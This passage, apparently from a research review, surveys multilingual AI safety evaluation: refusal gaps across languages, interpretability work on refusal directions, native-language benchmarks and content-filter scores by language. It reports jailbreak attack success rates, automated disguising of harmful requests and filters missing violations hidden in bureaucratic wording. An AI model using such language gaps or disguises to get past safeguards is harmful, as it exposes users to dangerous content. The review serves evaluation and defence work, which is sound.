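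Translation quality explains even less, about 1%, but a few very bad translations produce very large gaps. Translations that native speakers rated poor or unintelligible had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated good or excellent. The prompts with extreme gaps included six severe mistranslations. In one, a question about selling drugs to children became a question about selling medicine in Bengali.

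Zhang and colleagues also report that the gaps tend to be largest for physical harms, such as theft, property crime and weapons, and smaller for abstract ones, such as discrimination. They link this to earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears. Theft has the highest average τ among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.0, but a single prompt about hot-wiring a car, which is mistranslated in Bengali, accounts for seven of the top 15 entries. Without that prompt's entries in eight languages, theft averages about 2.1, roughly the same as discrimination. Weapons still have a higher average (2.7), but so does fraud (2.8), which is not a physical harm. On XSafety, the largest gaps were in two categories of manipulative instructions.

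The list of the largest gaps also depends on the baseline language. When Zhang and colleagues changed it, two lists of the top 100 typically had only about 55 entries in common. Grading errors may also affect the list, because three model judges disagreed on 18% of the answers with the largest gaps and 10% of the rest. τ is therefore more useful for choosing which prompts to recheck than for ranking kinds of harm.

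The prompts are another weakness. If developers trained their models on MultiJail's published English text, that would exaggerate the gap between English and other languages for models that are safest in English, but it could not explain why other models are least safe in English. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as fairly open to a harmless reading. One of them asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online, and a helpful answer to it would not be a safety failure.

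### Evidence from inside open models

The Stanford study covers only commercial models that outsiders access through the developers' systems, so it could not examine the models' internal activity. Other researchers have examined it in small open models, where anyone can record it. Most of these models show the more familiar pattern of weaker refusal in low-resource languages, so the results do not apply directly to Grok.

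Much of this work concerns the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with declining a request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's refusal direction is nearly the same across the languages in which it reliably refuses, but that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English.

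Only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, failed to refuse 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. These figures may overstate the harm, since an incoherent reply also counts as a failure to refuse. The English and Belarusian refusal directions strongly influenced refusals in most of the other languages, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no influence, even in their own languages. Strengthening the English direction cut the failure rate in Tajik to 43%, so safety learned in English partly carried over.

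The mechanism for safety that languages share within a model may involve very few neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies a set of neurons, fewer than 0.3% of the total, that influences safety in many languages. Strengthening them made refusals more consistent across languages.

Researchers disagree about why refusal fails in low-resource languages. The model may have no usable internal signal that a request is harmful, or it may have the signal but not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that the second is often the case. The three models it tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. But a measure of harmfulness learned from high-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The harmful prompts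 scored lower there than in high-resource languages, often too low to set off a refusal.

Aziz and colleagues then recalibrated this measure with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language and used it to steer the models. In low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Such a small adjustment could hardly have worked if the signal had been missing altogether.

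*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* appears to contradict this. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili, harmful prompts usually kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal, although Kiswahili in a Llama model kept about 27%. But this paper measures how large the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is compared with English, while the other measures whether the two groups get different scores. A small difference can still separate the groups well if the scores within each group vary little. This cannot explain every result, because in some cases, such as Amharic in Llama, the signal pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

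A more serious objection is that Aziz and colleagues used harmless prompts that look nothing like harmful ones, so a measure could separate the two sets by style alone. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, therefore used XSTest, an English test set that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, and translated it into nine languages. The table shows how often a measure learned in English ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in Qwen2.5-7B; guessing would give 50%.

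| Language | Obviously harmless prompts (%) | Harmless prompts with alarming wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| French | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Hindi | 100.0 | 93.1 |
| Telugu | 99.8 | 79.1 |
| Kiswahili | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Amharic | 97.7 | 56.1 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. The apparent signal of harmfulness in Amharic therefore seems to reflect mostly style. In Telugu and Kiswahili, some real signal of harmfulness remains, but much less than the easier test suggests.

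Translation could also explain the drop in separation. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation score, but separation fell by 21 percentage points in Telugu, four in Arabic and two in Vietnamese. The way models split words into pieces may also contribute. Telugu words break into many more pieces than French ones, and such differences in splitting accounted for roughly half of the difference between high- and low-resource languages, though nine languages are too few to be confident.

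The translation check compares strings of characters, so it can miss a small error that reverses the meaning. Such errors are a particular problem for XSTest, because one word often determines whether a prompt is harmful, as with killing a process versus killing a person. The paper also describes its data inconsistently, since one passage calls both the harmful and the harmless prompts safe requests. Native speakers would need to check the Telugu, Kiswahili and Amharic prompts before anyone could attribute the whole drop to the models.

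## Tests written for a particular language, culture or legal system

Translated tests miss many local harms. In Japan, for instance, a user might ask a chatbot to recommend a well-paid *yami-baito*, a shady part-time job that can draw people into crime. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) includes this request in a dataset of 1,800 questions that people wrote in Japanese.

Insults, laws, taboos and ways of speaking cause the same difficulty. An American slur translated into Malay may offend nobody, while the insults Malay speakers actually use go untested. Some countries prosecute people for blasphemy or insulting the monarch. In Türkiye, throwing away bread is disrespectful. Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, a creole-like form of English, and switch between languages as they talk. A translation into standard Malay or Tamil does not reproduce this.

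Designers of matched tests deliberately remove local material, as Wang and colleagues did for XSafety. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives an example of what they removed, a question about immigrants and crime in the Beijing-Shanghai-Guangzhou region.

The Japanese dataset gives a rough idea of how much a translated test leaves out. Suzuki and colleagues did not ask their writers for anything specifically Japanese, yet 27% of the questions had some culture-specific content. The other 73% could probably have come from a good translation.

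### A test that began in Japanese

Yong and colleagues found that safety researchers rarely study a language other than English on its own, so AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset, is unusual. Suzuki and colleagues took its categories from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset whose questions GPT-4 generated, but paid annotators to write new questions and reference answers. Members of LLM-jp, the Japanese research consortium behind the project, also contributed questions to the first version, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). The current version reserves 336 questions for testing, six for each of 56 kinds of harm, and offers the rest as training data.

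The questions contain no tricks to get around a model's safeguards. Many deserve an answer, so a refusal is not always the best reply. Graders therefore score answers on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 are unsafe, 3 is safe but useless or has other major problems, and 4 and 5 are safe and helpful. Suzuki and colleagues report the share of answers that score 1 or 2 (the violation rate) and the share that score 4 or 5 (the acceptable response rate).

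In August 2024, three people graded 12 models' answers to 183 questions, and a supervisor settled the larger disagreements. Results varied widely across the models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Japanese models.

In a separate experiment, the team added the training questions to the data for a Japanese model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the violation rate fell from 44.5% to 15.3%, and the acceptable response rate rose from 43.6% to 71.9%. About 12% of answers were in the middle category before the change and 13% after, so the model did not become safer by giving useless answers. However, the test questions came from the same project as the training questions, so the model may have improved less on other kinds of requests.

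### Three kinds of prompt in twelve languages

LinguaSafe combines about 45,000 native, transcreated and literally translated items in English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese, Czech, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian, Serbian, Malay and Bengali.

Most of the native items are posts from forums and social media. Ning and colleagues collected them with the help of native speakers and used two content filters to pick out the harmful ones. The filtering may have removed some of the most valuable material, because a local insult that neither filter flagged would not be in the benchmark.

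For the transcreated items, a machine translates an English prompt, a language model then checks the translation and corrects it if necessary, and a person reviews the result. The process also replaces names, addresses, currencies and idioms with local ones. In samples of 500 items, plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, and this process reduced those rates to 12% and 3%.

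The instructions also let transcreators make a prompt more harmful, but never less, so that prompts aren't weakened as some were in MultiJail's translations. But if transcreators often make prompts more harmful than the English originals, models will look less safe in the other languages than they are.

Ning and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 by asking each to pick out the unsafe prompts from a list of five and by sending it prompts as a user would. They combined the results into a vulnerability score, where lower is safer. They conclude that most models did significantly better in English, but English had the lowest score for only four of the nine. GPT-4o did better in English, scoring 15.6 compared with 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English but 5.9 in Thai and 7.0 in Arabic, where it was also oversensitive to harmless prompts.

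The combined score is hard to interpret. Half of it is a "true negative rate", a term that normally refers to correct answers, so it should not count as vulnerability. This may only be a wording error. The paper also gives Claude an average of 12.0, although Claude's scores in the 12 languages average 15.5.

### Hate speech in Singapore's languages

SGToxicGuard focuses on hateful language in Singapore. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) took hateful statements from two earlier datasets, one of which contains local slurs and expressions in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They turned the statements into about 21,700 prompts, including English ones for comparison. They then tested six models on three tasks. Two of the models, SeaLLM and SEA-LION, were adapted to Southeast Asian languages.

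In the conversation task, a model replies to someone who has just made a hateful statement. In the question-answering task, it fills a blank in a hateful statement with one of 15 social groups or with a neutral option. In the composition task, it rewrites a hateful statement as an engaging tweet. The table shows the percentage of hateful tweets.

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
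|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| SEA-LION | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |

The difference between the English and Singlish results is remarkable, since Singlish is largely based on English. A developer who tested Qwen only in standard English would have found almost no problem. SeaLLM produced more hateful tweets in Singlish than any other model, even though it was adapted for the region.

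The results also depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o mini wrote hateful tweets from 45% of the Tamil statements, but gave hateful replies to only 0.4% of the same statements in conversation. In the fill-in-the-blank task, it chose a social group 3% of the time in English and 73% in Tamil. Other models were more vulnerable in conversation. When the prompt included two examples of hateful replies, SEA-LION's rate of hateful replies rose to 61.5% in Chinese, compared with 8.8% in English.

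Some of the gaps may come from differences between the sets of statements. There are 2,563 statements in English and 1,581 in Malay, so the sets do not match item by item, and the Singlish prompts differ from the English ones in content as well as dialect. GPT-4o mini also judged the conversations and tweets, including those it generated, although Hu and colleagues report that its judgments agreed well with human ones on a sample.

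### Local crimes and hidden taboos

XL-SafetyBench covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, with one language for each country. Its 5,500 items fall into two parts, one on harmful requests and one on cultural mistakes.

The first part has 450 prompts per country. Half of the 50 kinds of harm are the same everywhere and half are local, such as *jeonse* fraud in South Korea. Language models searched the web for local harms and wrote candidate requests, and other models screened them. Two native speakers per country then chose the best requests. An automated attacker disguised each request in three ways, and Choi and colleagues kept disguises that had already worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

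The second part has 100 scenarios per country, and native speakers again made the final selection. In each scenario, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions in passing something that would cause offence or break the law, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. The model passes if its answer acknowledges the problem. Choi and colleagues call the share of relevant answers that do this the cultural sensitivity rate. The table gives percentages for six of the ten leading models tested.

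| Model | Attack success, US | Attack success, UAE | Attack success, ten countries | Cultural sensitivity, ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 40.4 | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 26.2 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 78.4 | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 | 68.7 | 92.0 | 11.5 |

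The comparison between developers may be unfair to OpenAI and Google, because every prompt had already worked on one of their older models and their newer models may share some weaknesses with the older ones. This cannot explain the results for Llama or for Mistral Large 3, which gave unsafe answers to 98.8% of the prompts.

Requests about local harms succeeded only slightly more often than requests about shared ones, with average attack success rates of 45.3% and 44.2%. But the requests about shared harms also mention local banks, apps and laws, so the comparison does not show how often literal translations would succeed.

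In the cultural part, models often recognised a taboo when the user asked about it in a short, direct message but missed it when it was a detail in a longer request. The average recognition rate fell from 83.2% to 49.9%, and Grok's fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. The longer requests differ from the short ones in ways other than length, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from length alone.

Choi and colleagues also compared English and local-language prompts for seven of the countries. Average cultural sensitivity was about 47.5% in both. Models did slightly better in the local language for the three European countries and slightly better in English for the other four. Testers could therefore find many cultural blind spots with English prompts, if someone who knows the country writes them.

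### When weak language ability looks like safety

Choi and colleagues also ran the harmful requests on 27 models built for particular countries or languages. They sorted the answers into three groups, which together make up 100%: unsafe answers, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies. Besides the attack success rate, which is the share of unsafe answers, they report a second measure:

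Neutral-safe rate = irrelevant or incoherent replies ÷ all valid answers

Among the 27 local models, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81). Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety" and warn that a low attack success rate can simply mean that a model failed to produce usable answers.

The correlation exaggerates the point, as the paper partly acknowledges. An answer cannot be both unsafe and irrelevant, so the more answers are irrelevant, the fewer can be unsafe. If every model properly refused exactly 30% of the prompts, the correlation would be −1 regardless of why the models gave irrelevant answers.

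Results for individual models are better evidence. Seven of the local models had an attack success rate below 35%, and four of these gave irrelevant replies more often than proper refusals. The table gives percentages for those four and for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model with a very different pattern of results.

| Model | Country | Unsafe answers | Irrelevant or incoherent replies | Proper refusals |
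|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |

CroissantLLM had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.4, but that doesn't by itself show that it is safer. CroissantLLM scored close to chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test, as did Kumru. CroissantLLM's 8% rate also excludes 100 of the 450 prompts, most of them because they were too long for it. If all 100 were counted as unsafe, its rate would be about 28%.

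The main cause is probably a lack of general ability rather than local origin. Twelve of the 27 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards. Models with up to 50 billion parameters gave irrelevant replies about 22% of the time on average, compared with 12% for larger ones. Local models don't generally look safe either, since their attack success rate averaged over 60% in every size group.

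This problem does not explain every low rate outside English, since Zhang and colleagues found little sign of it in Grok's answers.

### Categories taken from regulations

BabelSafe, called ML-Bench in an earlier version, takes its definition of harm from government documents. It uses 17 sources for 13 language settings, with French and Canadian French counted separately. AIR-Bench 2024 is an earlier example of this approach, with 5,694 prompts based on risk categories in regulations and policies. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of adapting prompts to a country's political situation, cites it.

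Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 read each document in its original language, extract rules article by article and group them into categories. Language models then wrote requests that broke each rule and similar requests that complied with it. Harder versions hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language, and some add an automated attack. The benchmark also includes safe and unsafe answers, bringing the total to about 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing.

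Five language models labelled each item, and Zhao and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. Lawyers and graduate researchers checked the extracted rules. Ten people per language setting judged a sample of 80 items and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. BabelSafe is native only in that its prompts were not translated, since no native speaker wrote them. It tests content filters rather than chatbots, and most of the filters missed the great majority of the harder violations.

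Differences between the method's categories do not always reflect differences in law. The Italian and Spanish categories both come entirely from the EU's AI Act, yet the method produced 13 for Italian and nine for Spanish. Many of the rules also concern the duties of AI companies, such as registering a system or arranging human oversight. An "unsafe" request may ask for help avoiding one of these duties, which is very different from asking for help with violence.

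Some of the sources are not binding law. They include draft bills from Brazil and Türkiye, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A more fundamental objection to law-based tests is that they can count compliance with a government's limits on speech as safety. China's rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. If a test adopts such rules, a filter can score higher by blocking political criticism. A developer who trains a filter on the test's data would then spread the restriction to other products.

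Zhao and colleagues offer a partial reply, saying that their results show whether a text conflicts with a stated rule, not whether a company or product meets its legal obligations. An operator may well need to know whether its filter can apply a given country's rules, whatever anyone thinks of them. But the benchmark labels violations "unsafe", and its main results combine all 13 language settings in a single score. Separate results by country and type of rule would make it much easier to distinguish protection from censorship.

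Other tests also involve political choices. AnswerCarefully's reference answers follow principles agreed by the G7 countries, including support for human rights and democracy, and English benchmarks reflect Western norms. BabelSafe, by contrast, adopts whatever a government has written down.

XL-SafetyBench handles speech laws better. Its cultural scenarios include laws on blasphemy and insults to the monarch, but a model passes by recognising the problem and does not have to refuse. It can warn a user that a post might lead to arrest without treating the post itself as harmful.

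### What can be compared without matched prompts

Native prompts still allow a fair comparison of models within one language, because every model gets the same prompts. In XL-SafetyBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.9% of the South Korean prompts and Mistral Large 3 to 99.1%. Comparisons between countries are much weaker because the prompts differ. The average attack success rate was 57.0% for the UAE and 34.5% for the United States, but the Arabic prompts may be harder or better disguised.

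Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on the UAE prompts than on the US prompts, but Llama 4 Maverick did better. If the UAE prompts were just harder, every model should do worse on them, so some of the variation must come from how particular models handle particular countries or languages. The test cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of language because it has only one language per country.

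Whether Grok appears safer in English can depend on the test. On MultiJail's matched prompts, Grok models were least safe in English. On XL-SafetyBench, Grok 4.20 was far safer on the US prompts, with an attack success rate of 3.1%, than on prompts for other countries, where the rate ranged from 21% to 48%. The two tests used different prompts and mostly different versions of Grok, and only XL-SafetyBench disguised every request. These results don't yet support a general claim that Grok is safer or less safe in English.

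Little evidence exists on whether native prompts produce more unsafe answers than translated ones. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which native toxic text drew more toxic output from models than translated text did. LinguaSafe includes the prompts needed for a direct comparison, but Ning and colleagues do not report separate results for its three kinds of prompt. The stronger argument for native prompts is that they reveal failures that a translated test does not cover, such as a model overlooking a taboo.

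Some tests are designed to keep both advantages. AnswerCarefully now has English translations and labels showing whether each question refers to Japan and whether changing the names would be enough to adapt it to another country. The labels support an effort by government AI safety institutes to create tests in more languages.

Researchers can also write prompts for a region and then translate them into its languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) did this with 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and politics in South Asia, and tested ten models in 12 Indic languages. They report that verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of the prompts. If this means the same verdict in all 12 languages, the figure is less alarming than it seems, because a model that gave safe answers 85% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would receive the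 same verdict in all 12 only about 14% of the time.

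## Benchmarks of separate content filters

A content filter is easier to test than a chatbot because it gives a verdict instead of free text that has to be graded. Testers run messages already labelled "safe" or "unsafe" through the filter and count how often its verdicts match the labels. Repeating this in each language gives the filter's recall, false positive rate and F1 score for that language. These scores depend on accurate labels, because a correct verdict counts as an error if the label is wrong.

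Testers score a filter's verdicts on prompts and on answers separately. If someone asks how to forge a passport and the model refuses, the prompt is harmful but the answer is safe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested whether filters can judge the answer separately from the prompt by giving each prompt one safe and one unsafe answer. A filter trained on ordinary data handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly, because it was mostly judging the prompt. A benchmark in which harmful prompts nearly always come with harmful answers would not reveal this problem.

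### The main test sets

PolyGuardPrompts is the most widely used multilingual test of filters. *Shieldstral* (2026), a report on another filter, lists 29,240 items in 17 languages. The test combines machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, with real conversations between people and models, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). People checked the translations. Each item has labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) note in *CultureGuard* that PolyGuard, the project behind the test, depends on labels from GPT-4o.

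Eleven of the 17 languages are European. The others are Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so a good average does not show that a filter works in Bengali, Telugu or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

RTP-LX covers more languages, but it is about insults, slurs and other abusive text, whereas PolyGuardPrompts is mainly about requests for harmful help. It has over 1,000 toxic prompts per language, which people translated and annotated by hand. Some of the prompts are offensive only in a particular culture. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves RTP-LX out because an insult is not a request for the model to do anything.

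A filter can therefore score well on one set and badly on the other even if it handles the languages well. In *SingGuard*, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a precision of about 95% on both sets, but its recall was 58% on PolyGuardPrompts and 29% on RTP-LX. WildGuard's F1 was 0.77 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.55 on RTP-LX.

Developers also test filters on MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming, a collection of harmful prompts in several languages. These sets have few or no harmless prompts. In Joshi and colleagues' results, precision outside English works out at 100% on all three because there were no harmless prompts to flag by mistake. A filter that blocked every message would get a perfect F1 score on a set with no harmless prompts.

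### How developers add languages

Most developers start with English data and extend it to other languages. The table shows where five filters get their training data.

| Filter | Languages in training | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | WildGuardMix, translated, plus real conversations |
| CultureGuard | 9 | Aegis 2.0 (English), partly adapted to other cultures, then translated |
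| CREST | 13 | Aegis 2.0, translated |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46 | English prompts written by language models, then translated |
| BabelGuard | 13 language settings, plus added data | BabelSafe, plus samples of PolyGuard's and CultureGuard's data |

PolyGuard is the simplest case. Its developers translated the English data on a large scale, and its training set has about 1.9 million examples.

CultureGuard, from NVIDIA, adds a step before translation. One language model picks out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrites them for the target culture, changing details such as names, festivals and foods. Four models then label the new version, and the example stays in the dataset only if the majority agrees with the original label. After machine translation, the text is translated back into English as a further check, and an English filter must give it the same label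 as before.

These checks remove many errors, but they also discard examples whose safety differs between cultures. For example, if a joke is harmless in the United States but a serious insult in India, its label should change, but the method would discard it. Cultural adaptation raised average F1 across eight tests only slightly, from 81.7 out of 100 with translation alone to 82.8. On the culture-specific prompts in CultureGuard's own test set, F1 rose from 93.0 to 94.8, but on RTP-LX it fell slightly.

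Adding training languages helped CultureGuard most at first. Its F1 on prompts in 17 languages was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. This suggests that a filter can learn a lot about languages missing from its training data, although the test languages were mostly European or widely written Asian ones.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a filter from XLM-R, a language model originally trained on 100 languages. They translated MultiJail into all 100, measured how XLM-R represents each language and sorted the languages into eight clusters. They then trained the filter on 13 languages, at least one from each cluster, expecting the others in the cluster to benefit.

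The results support the idea for related languages. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly better than a version trained on Sindhi itself (85.6). In Assamese, the version trained on Assamese did slightly better. The full model's average F1 was between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven low-resource languages that were not in its training data, compared with 86.3 in English.

The claim that CREST supports 100 languages is only partly tested, since the main tests cover 24. All the non-English text in those tests is machine-translated, like the training data, and several of the test sets contain mostly harmful prompts. JBB-Behaviors, however, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A filter that flagged everything would score 66.7 on it, and the smaller version of CREST scored 67.0 in Pashto, 66.4 in Hausa and 62.4 in Thai.

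CREST also did worse on naturally collected text than on translated text. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected cultural examples, the larger version scored 56.8, compared with 75.7 for PolyGuard. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of machine-translated data.

Another approach is to translate the user's message rather than the training data. X-Guard, which Upadhayay and Behzadan introduced in 2025, uses one model to translate the message into English and a second to judge it and explain the verdict. The second model needs to work well only in English, but it cannot judge any slang or threat that the translation loses. Bansal and Mishra criticise the accuracy of the translations that X-Guard depends on, but they do not include X-Guard in their own comparison, and neither do Joshi and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues.

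Joshi and colleagues tested IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off. On PolyGuardPrompts, reasoning raised F1 in Thai from 44 to 51 but lowered it in the other eight languages, including English, where it fell from 84 to 80.

The US company Astroware released HaloGuard 1.0 in July 2026. An early version learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger because Astroware had translated only harmful prompts. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Astroware then paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic with similar wording, and translated both.

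A language model also checked whether each harmful prompt had kept its meaning in translation. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. Astroware turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. That was probably better than discarding nearly all the data, but the languages with the least reliable translation now get the fewest checks.

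### Results by language

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) is one of the most recent papers to compare many filters language by language. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and its loose mode as safe.

| Filter | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Eight others | Average |
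|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 89.3 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 88.8 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 86.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.8 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.8 | 70.9 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.4 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
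| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 82.6 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 56.6 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 47.2 |

Every filter scored highest in English, but the gap between English and the filter's weakest language in the table ranged from 4.5 to about 40 points. WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard scored the same in English but 32 points apart in Arabic. WildGuard's developers built it for English, so its weakness in Arabic is expected, but an English test would not reveal it.

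A buyer who chooses by the average can also pick the wrong filter. WildGuard has a higher average than Llama Guard 3, yet Llama Guard 3 is 11 points better in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but did worse in every column.

The column for the eight other languages has the same problem, because it combines Hindi and Thai with German, Dutch and Swedish. Joshi and colleagues' results on the same prompts show how much a filter's scores can differ between these languages. Granite Guardian 3.3, without reasoning, scored 76.7 in German, 69.3 in Hindi and 44.3 in Thai. PolyGuard's scores varied much less, from 83.0 in Hindi to 87.5 in English.

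The gaps are larger on RTP-LX. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, and NVIDIA's NemoGuard scored 95.4 and 21.1. Llama Guard 3 had almost no gap, with 50.0 in English and an average of 46.6, but only because it also did badly in English.

Much less evidence exists for African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested filters in ten of them, including Google's ShieldGemma and a model with only 270 million parameters. The filters performed worse than in English, although small models trained for the task were competitive with ShieldGemma.

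### False alarms

Two filters with almost the same F1 can differ greatly in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) compares its filter, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, with Qwen3Guard 4B. Their F1 scores were within one point in English and in five other languages. But on one measure of false alarms, Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of the items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

*HaloGuard 1.0* is unusual in reporting misses and false alarms separately for groups of languages. The table gives results for the smaller of its two models.

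| Languages | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | Harmful prompts missed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 |
| European (the source also lists Semitic) | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 |
| Average | 23.9 | 1.9 | 86.1 |

This filter caught over 90% of harmful prompts in every group, but in the Indic group it also flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless ones. The larger model still flagged 60.7% of them. Reporting only recall would hide these false alarms. Real users would probably see fewer of them, because benchmarks tend to include many harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

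The averages suggest that the two weak groups, Indic and Southeast Asian, contain only Hindi and Thai respectively. These are the only languages from those groups in PolyGuardPrompts, and weighting each group by its number of languages in that set reproduces both the average false positive rate and the average F1. If the groups do contain only one language each, the table doesn't cover the filter's other Indic and Southeast Asian languages, such as Telugu and Malay. The two results of 86.1 that *HaloGuard 1.0* presents as agreement between two separate tests would also come from the same test.

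The paper's text compares these false positive rates with 4.3% for English, a figure from a different group of tests. The 22.1% in the table is the fairer comparison. Against that figure, the filter is no worse in the European languages and about the same in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, but it has a serious problem in Hindi and Thai.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the filter's weak results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to a shortage of harmful training examples. Its own data do not fit this explanation well. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the filter did much better.

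### Filters that apply a written rule

A general filter learns a fixed definition of harm, but some newer ones, such as BabelGuard-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can take a rule as input along with the message and decide whether the message breaks it. Zhao and colleagues compared BabelGuard with 11 other filters on BabelSafe, their benchmark based on government documents. The table gives percentages for some of the filters, with all languages combined. The disguised requests hide a violation in professional or bureaucratic language.

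| Filter | Recall, direct requests | False positives, direct requests | Recall, disguised requests | False positives, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99 | 6 | 97 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 |
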